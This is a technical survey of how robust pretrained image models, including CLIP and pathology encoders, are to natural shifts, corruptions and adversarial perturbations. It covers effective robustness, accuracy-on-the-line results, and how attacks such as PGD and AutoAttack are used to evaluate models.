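# Robustness of Pretrained Models to Distribution Shift Before Adaptation

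## Pretrained models, adaptation and the kinds of shift

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a large, general collection of data before anyone fits it to a particular task. The network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Pretraining often needs no human labels, because the right answers can come from the data itself. For example, developers can hide part of an image and train the network to fill it in, or make two altered copies of an image and train the network to match them. Pretraining on images usually produces an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its features, or embedding) for later steps to use. Adaptation is any step that fits the pretrained model to a task, and the starting model is the model before that step.

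The reference distribution is the source of the data used to adapt a model. A distribution shift is a difference between the reference distribution and the data the model is later used on. Accuracy usually falls under a shift, sometimes badly. Part of the drop comes from the adaptation, and part was already present in the pretrained model.

Pathology is a convenient running example because hospitals differ in how they slice, stain and scan tissue. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, includes a task in which a classifier decides whether a small patch of a lymph node slide contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from a hospital not used in training.

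### Ways of adapting a model

Methods for turning a pretrained model into a working classifier differ mainly in which weights they change. Zero-shot use changes none. The user describes the classes in words, and the model picks the description that best fits the input. In-context learning also leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples into the model's input, such as four patches with their diagnoses, followed by the patch to be classified. The examples affect the answer only while they are in the input.

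Linear probing trains one new final layer on frozen features. For the tissue classifier, this layer is little more than a weighted sum and a threshold. If the encoder produces very different features for the same tissue on a different scanner, a probe trained on one scanner can do little to correct the difference. Full fine-tuning continues training every weight, including the encoder's. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) note in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that it typically beats linear probing and zero-shot use on the reference distribution, but this does not establish that it also does better under a shift.

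Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of added or selected weights and freezes the rest. The best-known version, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a "rank" of 32, that means 64,000 trainable numbers where full fine-tuning would have a million. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies rank-32 LoRA to seven pathology encoders. The added weights come to between 2.7% and 4.4% of each encoder, and after training they merge into the original matrices, which leaves an ordinary encoder of the original size. (The training there serves no diagnostic task. Its aim is a better starting model, so the same technique can work on either side of the line between starting model and adaptation.)

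Test-time adaptation comes last, after deployment, when the model adjusts to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. A common method updates only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network.

### CLIP

Much of the evidence on images comes from one family of models. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that they trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives $N^2$ similarities. Training pushes up the $N$ similarities that belong to true pairs and pushes down the $N^2 - N$ others. Write $I_i$ and $T_j$ for the embeddings, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ for a temperature that training also sets. The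 loss for image $i$ is then

$$-\log \frac{\exp(I_i \cdot T_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(I_i \cdot T_j/\tau)}$$

and the full loss averages this with its mirror image, in which each text has to find its picture.

Classification then needs no further training. The user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", the text encoder embeds the descriptions, and the model picks the class whose embedding is closest to that of the image. The class embeddings act as the weights of a linear probe, except that they come from text instead of labelled examples. Used this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photo benchmark ImageNet, without any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. It was weak on lymph node tumours, though. Tissue slides are rare on the internet, and work on them mostly relies on specialist encoders pretrained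 on slides.

### Another hospital, a noisy scan, an attacked scan

The move to another hospital is a natural shift, meaning that no attacker caused it and nobody designed it. In the experiment by Koh and colleagues, standard image networks classified 93.2% of patches correctly at the hospitals that supplied the training slides and 70.3% at the new one. Both figures vary a lot between training runs (standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points). They also come from different patches, so some of the gap could be because the new hospital's patches are harder to classify. Raw drops in accuracy are also hard to compare between models, so researchers often report effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what baseline models with the same reference accuracy achieve.

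Pathology encoders remain sensitive to distribution shift even when they are pretrained on slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compares ten of them, finds that their robustness to differences between medical centres varies widely, and links errors in downstream predictions to those differences. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* provides a cleaner test, using a public dataset in which neighbouring slices of the same tissue went through 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Given one tile, each encoder is used to find the same spot among 256 candidates from a different scanner or a different stain. Before any modification, the seven encoders succeeded between 75% and 98% of the time across scanners, and between 56% and 83% across stains. The stain figures slightly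 understate the encoders' robustness, since neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells. Any sensitivity the search detects at this stage comes from the pretrained models themselves.

A corruption is a synthetic change to an image that is not designed to fool the model. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022) defines nine for pathology: JPEG compression, pixelation, two types of blur, changes in brightness, saturation and hue, pen marks, and air bubbles. Each has five severities, giving 45 test conditions. In *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) identified 21 types, also at five severities, by examining physical causes from tissue preparation to imaging. Corruptions allow controlled experiments because the experimenter has the clean original, knows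 the label has not changed, and can vary one factor at a time. However, the results may not carry over to real shifts. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a model fail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, added one faint, fixed noise pattern to every image in a test set of colorectal tissue. The pattern changes no pixel value by more than 20 units (presumably out of 255). The accuracy of a linear probe on the features of Virchow2, a leading pathology encoder, fell from 97.23% to 25.52%, although the team had built the pattern on a different encoder, UNI2-h. On UNI2-h, accuracy fell to 12.27%, about chance for nine tissue types. The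 probe stayed the same throughout, so the drop came from changes in the frozen features, where the clusters of different tissue types merged.

### The same three changes as risks

In machine learning the risk of a model is its average loss over a distribution. Let $f_\theta$ be the classifier with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ the loss, $D$ the reference distribution over images $x$ and labels $y$, and $D'$ the distribution at the new hospital. Let $C$ be a distribution over random changes $c$, such as blurs of varying strength. Then

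$$R_{\text{natural}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{corruption}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\ell(f_\theta(c(x)), y)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{adversarial}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The condition under the maximum lets the attacker pick any point within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the image. The subscript $p$ specifies how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$, the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value, and with $p = 2$, to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Adversarial training chooses $\theta$ to make this last risk small.

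The formula takes the maximum separately for each image, so the attacker can choose a different $\delta$ each time. The single fixed pattern above is therefore a weaker attack than the formula allows. When Wang and colleagues fitted a separate pattern to each image, accuracy on those images fell from 97.37% to 0.00%.

The radius matters just as much, and a robustness figure is close to meaningless without it. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked 450 tiles from kidney cancer slides with the same algorithm at several radii. At $\epsilon = 0.0015$, the attack succeeded on 50% of tiles against a ResNet and on 14% against a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, roughly where people start to notice the noise, the figures were 64%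 and 61%, so testing only at the small radius would have made the transformer look robust.

Random noise does far less harm than an attack of the same size. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that most networks tolerate random noise of very large variance, while virtually any image has some tiny perturbation that flips the answer. A linear score shows how both can be true. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 27,648 numbers in a 96 by 96 pixel colour patch, with weights of equal size but mixed signs. An attacker who may move each number by $\epsilon$ moves every one in the harmful direction, so the effects add up to $27{,}648$ times $\epsilon$ times the size of a weight. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, and their total is typically about $\sqrt{27{,}648} \approx 166$ times $\epsilon$ times the size of a weight. Real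 networks are not linear, so this gives only a rough idea of the gap.

A small adversarial risk guarantees low values for the other two risks only when the changes stay inside the ball. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) stress in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* that changes in lighting, weather or background colour fall outside it. Brightening a whole photograph, for example, changes nearly every pixel by much more than any imperceptible $\epsilon$. The ball has no meaning for the new hospital, because a patch from there shows a different patient and has no original at the old hospital to lie close to.

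### Changing the weights instead

The shifts discussed so far change the input and keep the weights fixed. Weight sensitivity instead measures how much the loss rises when the inputs stay fixed and the weights change from $\theta$ to $\theta + u$, for a $u$ of a given size. Fine-tuning makes such a change, and so does rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. If the loss rises steeply around the starting weights, even modest fine-tuning may destroy features learned in pretraining.

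Input sensitivity and weight sensitivity are different quantities, and a model can have low sensitivity of one kind and high sensitivity of the other. In the linear score $w \cdot x$, again, changing the input by $\delta$ moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$, which for a fixed length of $\delta$ can be large only if the weights are large. Changing the weights by $u$ moves the score by $u \cdot x$, which depends on the size of the input.

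### What adaptation leaves as it was

Cohen-Wang and colleagues have a small theorem that shows why the starting point matters at all, given that adaptation could in principle overwrite it. Take logistic regression, which is a linear probe trained with the standard classification loss, and start from weights $w_{\text{init}}$. The gradient for each training example is a multiple of that example's input $x$. So gradient descent can only move the weights in directions that the training inputs span. Call that space $W_{\text{ref}}$. Provided the loss has a minimum and the learning rate suits, training ends at

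$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}} w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the reference data. The second is the part of the initial weights that lies outside the span, and training does not change this part.

In the tissue example, suppose one feature detects a bluish cast that none of the reference hospitals' scanners produce. The feature is zero on every training patch, so its weight stays at its initial value. At a hospital whose scanner does produce the cast, that initial value affects the diagnosis. Now suppose most tumour patches in the reference data come from one hospital with a recognisable stain. The stain then helps to predict the label, so the reference data determine its weight, and a better $w_{\text{init}}$ would not change it. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) constructs training sets of this second kind, in which diagnosis and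 hospital are increasingly correlated, to test how far the bias reaches predictions for whole slides.

Full fine-tuning of a deep network is more complicated than the theorem's setting. The features change during training, and the same weights process familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so adaptation can improve or damage behaviour on images unlike any in the task data. The theorem can guide the search, but experiments are needed to find which flaws in the starting model adaptation will not repair.

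## Measuring robustness to natural shifts and image corruptions

Most robustness measurements for image models start from ImageNet, whose standard version sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers measure a classifier's reference accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs, then its shifted accuracy on a second set that has compatible categories but differs in some other way. WILDS, the source of the hospital example, works the same way with field data.

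| Test set | Reference data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | New photographs, gathered by repeating the original procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | Sketches replace photographs |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions replace photographs |
| ObjectNet | ImageNet, 113 shared classes | Objects appear in a variety of scenes |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet, 200 classes | Unedited photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
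| ImageNet-C | ImageNet | Noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts, at five strengths |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Camera-trap photographs of animals | Traps in new places |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | Lymph node patches | A new hospital |

The shift in ImageNet-V2 is the hardest to identify, because its creators copied the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 78 standard classifiers on it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, and all of them were less accurate than on the original test set. People score about the same on both sets, so the new photographs are not simply harder.

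ImageNet-C is the only synthetic set in the table, and it is a poor substitute for the others. Across 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

### Why the raw score misleads

Taori and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show the problem with ranking models by their accuracy under shift. One model scores 80% on the reference set and 75% under shift, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, while the first model's fell by only 5. The second model's lead under shift could come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

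Ranking models by the size of the drop also has a problem, because drops tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Effective robustness avoids both problems, but calculating it requires knowing what shifted accuracy is normal at each level of reference accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

For many shifts, a model's accuracy on the reference data closely predicts its accuracy on the shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* trained more than 3,000 models and plotted shifted accuracy against reference accuracy, with one point per model. After the axes were rescaled, the points fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. More training data, longer training or different settings mostly moved a model along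 the line rather than off it.

The rescaling uses the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The probit converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1, and 97.7% to about 2. This spreads out the accuracies crowded near 100%. Some studies instead use the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has a similar effect.

*Accuracy on the Line* uses a simple model to show how such a line can arise. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the inputs $x$ be normally distributed around $y\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $w$ is correct when $w \cdot x$ has the same sign as $y$. Its accuracy is therefore $\Phi\big(w\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|w\|)\big)$, and the probit of its accuracy is $w\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|w\|)$.

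Now let the shift replace $\mu$ with $a\mu + b\Delta$ and $\sigma$ with $c\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{b}{c\sigma}\cdot\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\|w\|}$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If the shift direction is random in $d$ dimensions, this cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is tiny when $d$ is large. Every linear classifier therefore lies near the same line, with slope $a/c$.

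The argument holds only if $w$ is independent of $\Delta$. An attacker who picks $\Delta$ after seeing the model violates this condition, and pretraining data that contain information about the shift can violate it too. With such data, the cosine can be large and positive, and the pretrained model is then above the line.

### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness is the height above the line. Taori and colleagues fit a baseline $\beta$ to standard models, those trained without any special measure for robustness, and define

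$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

Take an invented trend with slope 1 and intercept $-0.3$ in probit units. For a model with 80% reference accuracy, the predicted shifted accuracy is

$$\beta(0.80) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.80) - 0.3\big) = \Phi(0.842 - 0.3) = \Phi(0.542) \approx 0.706$$

If the model scores 75% under shift, its effective robustness is $75 - 70.6 = 4.4$ percentage points. On the same trend line, a model with 95% reference accuracy would score 91.1% under shift, a loss of 3.9 points, while a model with 80% would lose 9.4 points. Both of these models have zero effective robustness because they lie on the line.

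A model can rise above the line and still get worse. Suppose somebody made the 75% model by modifying another one that had 84% reference accuracy and lay on the trend, which puts its shifted accuracy at 75.6%. The modification added 4.4 points of effective robustness and cost 0.6 points of accuracy on the shifted data. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention makes:

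$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

where $f'$ is the modified version of $f$.

Real models show the same split between effective and relative robustness. One test counts a model as correct on a video frame only if it also classifies all the surrounding frames correctly. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on this test, but their relative robustness averaged $-8.5$ points for networks of the ResNet-50 type. Although they lost less accuracy between a frame and its neighbours, they started from a much lower level, so an ordinary network would still have been the better choice for those videos.

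Small values of effective robustness should be interpreted with care because sampling error can be just as large. The video test has 1,109 images, so at 75% accuracy the sampling error alone is about 2.5 points either way. One of the higher values that Taori and colleagues report for accurate models on shifts between datasets is only 2.1 points.

### Which data count as the reference

*Accuracy on the Line* tested ImageNet classifiers zero-shot, without further training, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of it. In a plot of accuracy on one set against accuracy on the other, these models fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy than the line for models trained on CIFAR-10. They still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2. Since they were never fitted to CIFAR-10, this suggests that part of the usual drop comes from harder images.

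Researchers commonly use ImageNet accuracy as the reference for CLIP anyway, which makes zero-shot CLIP appear far above the trend. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed how much this result depends on the reference set. They trained one group of models on ImageNet and another, using CLIP's approach, on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, and tested both on ImageNet-V2. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models looked more robust. With a reference set built from YFCC images by matching captions to ImageNet class names, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust. A model does worse on the other group's reference data, which lowers its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and so makes its actual accuracy look more robust.

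Their remedy is to control for both accuracies at once. The baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x_1, x_2) = w_1\,\text{logit}(x_1) + w_2\,\text{logit}(x_2) + b$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets. The plane fits much better in some cases. For a comparison of ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on LAION, a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, the share of variation explained on ImageNet-R rose from 22% to 98%. The average effective robustness of the LAION models, over four shifted sets, fell from 5.96 points to 0.00.

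Some of that fall is to be expected, because the team used these same LAION models, among others, to fit the plane. CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION are a better test because they were not used in the fit. With the two-reference baseline, their average apparent advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

CLIP's accuracy on drawings is still real, and it still matters to a user who needs to classify drawings. But these results weaken the claim that CLIP-style training gives a model more accuracy under shift for a given level of accuracy on its own kind of data. The method requires a reference set for each model's training data, so it can't be applied to models trained on private data, including the original CLIP. It also does not show whether web-scale training data already contain the test shifts.

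### Where the line fails

Effective robustness has no clear meaning without a trend to serve as its baseline. The tissue classifier in *Accuracy on the Line* is an example. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% accuracy at the new one. The spread remained after averaging over ten training runs per model.

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is another case, and the simple model above helps to explain it. The derivation assumes that a shift scales the spread of the data equally in all directions. Ordinary Gaussian noise does not, because it is independent at each pixel, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together. When the team replaced this noise with noise that had the same correlations between pixels as the images, the share of variation explained by the line rose from 44% to 93%.

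Accuracy on ImageNet-A does not follow the linear trend with reference accuracy because of how the images were selected. The dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models with lower reference accuracy than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and scores rise steeply above that point. A large gain on ImageNet-A may therefore mean little more than that a model is now more accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select the images.

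Models that perform better on familiar data can even perform worse on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started from ten WILDS networks trained on the tissue task with different random seeds. They trained linear probes on each network's features, using ten seeds and one to ten passes over the data, for 1,000 probes in all. For nearly every network, as training length varied, the probes that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. These probes covered a narrow range of performance, so the team trained more in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed the probes in each set to rely on different features. The additional probes covered a wider range and showed the inverse relation clearly.

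Earlier studies had not reported such slopes, and Teney and colleagues showed why. When they kept only the probes with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band and the slopes disappeared. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. In these cases, the standard practice of picking the probe with the best reference accuracy would miss the best one for the new setting.

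The likely cause is a feature that helps on the reference data but misleads under shift, such as a background that appears with one class in the reference data and another in the shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to turn the correlation negative. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift in such conditions.

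Models that are more accurate in their original setting can also be more accurate on a shifted test set as a whole, yet less accurate on part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Olawale Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples from a second setting that the most accurate models got wrong. The team separated out examples that are hard for all models.

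The finding is meaningful because the subsets are semantically coherent, since a search like this will find some trend-breaking examples in any large test set by chance. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that benchmarks with a clean upward line leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. If so, the line's regularity is partly due to which test sets researchers have built.

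### The strength of the shift

ImageNet-C has five levels of corruption strength, and researchers often report only the average, which can hide large differences between levels. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of noise to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained small networks on the clean images and the mildest level. With ordinary training, the networks that did best at level 4 scored 77.8% there, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6.

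The ranking of training methods also changed between levels 4 and 6. CAD, one of more than 20 methods meant to improve generalisation, scored 94.1% at level 4, and Mixup, which trains on blends of images, scored 93.2%. At level 6, Mixup scored 69.2% and CAD 58.6%. With the larger ResNet-50, ordinary training and a method called spectral decoupling scored 97.4% and 97.8% at level 4 and were 22 points apart at level 6, although the results for ordinary training varied widely between runs.

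The team saw a similar pattern beyond the toy problem of noisy digits, on CIFAR-10 images altered to look like photographs taken in poor light. They also report that CLIP models adapted to a new task can lose disproportionately more accuracy than models trained from scratch under even a mild shift of a kind that was rare in pretraining. High accuracy on the reference data did not reveal this weakness. An accuracy curve over several shift strengths is therefore more informative than a single score, and for a pretrained model the mild end of the curve deserves as much attention as the severe end.

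### Tests built for web-scale models

Blur and compression are common on the web, so a good ImageNet-C score may show only that a model was trained on similar corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet validation images from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. They then tested 58 models on the resulting set of more than 130,000 images.

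The table shows results for one of the larger models, a vision transformer pretrained CLIP-style on LAION and later fine-tuned on ImageNet. It scored 99.8% on undistorted images. The last column shows its accuracy after further fine-tuning on over 336,000 training images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | What it does | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
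| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as bent vertical segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts segments of the image and its colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of cells in a grid | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images on top | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The extra fine-tuning checked whether scores were low because the distortions destroy the information needed to recognise the object. The right-hand column shows that most of that information remains, though the model may have learned to use cues that no person would. The averages are less informative because the designers intended them to be low. They set the maximum distortion strength so that either people or a mid-sized transformer would do no better than guessing.

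For comparison, 19 people classified distorted images in a laboratory over 11,400 trials, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best model and the best person scored about the same, though people beat every model at the strongest setting of vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people favors the models slightly, but hardly enough to explain such large gaps. The models' mistakes overlapped only partly with people's, scoring from 0 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means errors on exactly the same images.

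Whereas LAION-C distorts pixels without changing the scene, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) examines changes in what the picture shows. It tests 22 vision-language models on zero-shot classification, outlining objects and answering questions about images. The models include CLIP, its newer relative SigLIP2, and BLIP2, which combines an image encoder with a language model. For the last two tasks, the team mostly attached extra components to the image encoders, so the classification results are the most informative about pretrained models before adaptation.

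The team used three kinds of difficult image. The first contains misleading text, such as the word "dog" on a picture of a cat. One set of these images has 1,000 real photographs of objects with printed or handwritten labels stuck to them. The second is ImageNet-A, on which people score about 90%. For the third, a search procedure evolved text prompts over eight generations, fed them to an image generator, and kept those whose pictures of animals most often fooled a classifier. One of these prompts was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

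CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the generated animals was 38.25%, even though it had only ten classes to choose from. SigLIP2 did best on nearly all the tests, while CLIP models hardened against pixel attacks often did worse than ordinary CLIP. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each answer showed that CLIP's attention moved from the object to the text when the image contained a label.

Jia and colleagues call all three kinds of image natural. Under the usual definition of a natural shift, only ImageNet-A comes close, since the other two use labels and prompts chosen to cause errors. The 38.25% also depends on which classifier the search targeted, since a different target would have produced different images. The audit compares raw accuracies without a fitted baseline, so SigLIP2's lead may partly reflect higher accuracy in general. SigLIP2 also differs from CLIP in both its loss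 and its training data, and the audit cannot separate their effects.

All of these tests score one answer per image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 prompts, some text and some images, are grouped into families of four closely related variants, with tasks such as counting the mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when the score required consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

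Part of that fall would occur even if no variant were harder than another, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 88.5% of the time. Each family also began with a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on images than on text. Developers had already adapted all 18 models before release, so we cannot tell from the exam how much of the inconsistency was present after pretraining.

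## Measuring sensitivity to adversarial perturbations

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated bound on perturbation size. Adversarial risk is defined by the worst perturbation within that bound, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Researchers therefore search for a harmful perturbation and count the inputs for which they find none.

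### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, to make the loss smaller. PGD keeps the weights fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the pixels, to make the loss larger. With a limit on the largest change to any pixel value ($p = \infty$), each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(x^t + \gamma\,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

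where $\gamma$ is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and $S$ is the set of images within $\epsilon$ of the original $x$. The projection $\Pi_S$ returns the nearest image in $S$. For this norm it clips each value $z_j$ separately:

$$\Pi_S(z)_j = \min\big(\max(z_j,\; x_j - \epsilon),\; x_j + \epsilon\big)$$

With $p = 2$, the projection instead scales the whole change down to length $\epsilon$. In both cases, a further clip keeps the pixel values in the valid range.

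Taking the sign of the gradient moves every pixel value by the full step in its harmful direction, as in the attack on the linear score. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. Repeated small steps work better on real networks because the gradient changes as the input changes.

An image file usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software divides them by 255 before the network receives them. A radius of $8/255 \approx 0.031$ therefore lets each number change by at most 8. A pixel with the values (120, 64, 250) can range from (112, 56, 242) to (128, 72, 255). If the step size is 1/255 and the gradient for the red value stays positive, the red value reaches 128 after eight steps. The ninth step takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

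The usual perturbation radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Most studies count an image as a failure if the model misclassified it before the attack, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. A few studies measure robust accuracy only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives higher figures.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but a better search might find failures that the attack missed. A weak attack can therefore leave the measured value far too high.

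*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports an extreme case, a face-recognition network trained with a privacy defence called MID. The network's ordinary test accuracy is 95.0%. The paper tests it on 1,024 images at a perturbation radius of 0.031, using the four attacks in the table, which make up the standard test suite, AutoAttack.

| Attack | How it searches | Accuracy left (%) |
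|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with automatic step sizes, raising the standard loss | 0.9 |
| APGD-T | The same search, aimed at particular wrong classes | 0.9 |
| FAB-T | Looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong class | 16.9 |
| Square | Tries random square patches, using only the model's outputs | 88.8 |
| All four together | An image counts only if it survives every attack | 0.0 |

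Anyone who ran only Square would conclude that the network was highly robust. The same network without the defence scored 0.2% under Square, so MID made random search much harder without making the network robust. Other defences instead make the gradients useless to an attacker, but a search like Square, which needs no gradients, can expose the weakness.

Even a long PGD run can overestimate robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares 100-step PGD with AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. For eleven classifiers built to be robust, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A wide ResNet had the largest drop, from 48.4% to 42.4%. It beat a small transformer by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack. That 0.7-point gap is only seven images, so the order of the two models is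 uncertain, but the ResNet's six-point drop means that AutoAttack broke 60 images that PGD missed.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so different laboratories can run the same test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score models on fixed datasets, norms and radii, and distributes many of the models. RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts because a fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence. Researchers can also submit adaptive attacks, which they design for one model, and the leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy found as the "best known" figure.

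In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed a snapshot of the leaderboard that included 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. MeanSparse Swin-L ranked first, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.80% on unmodified images. MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations of its features around their mean.

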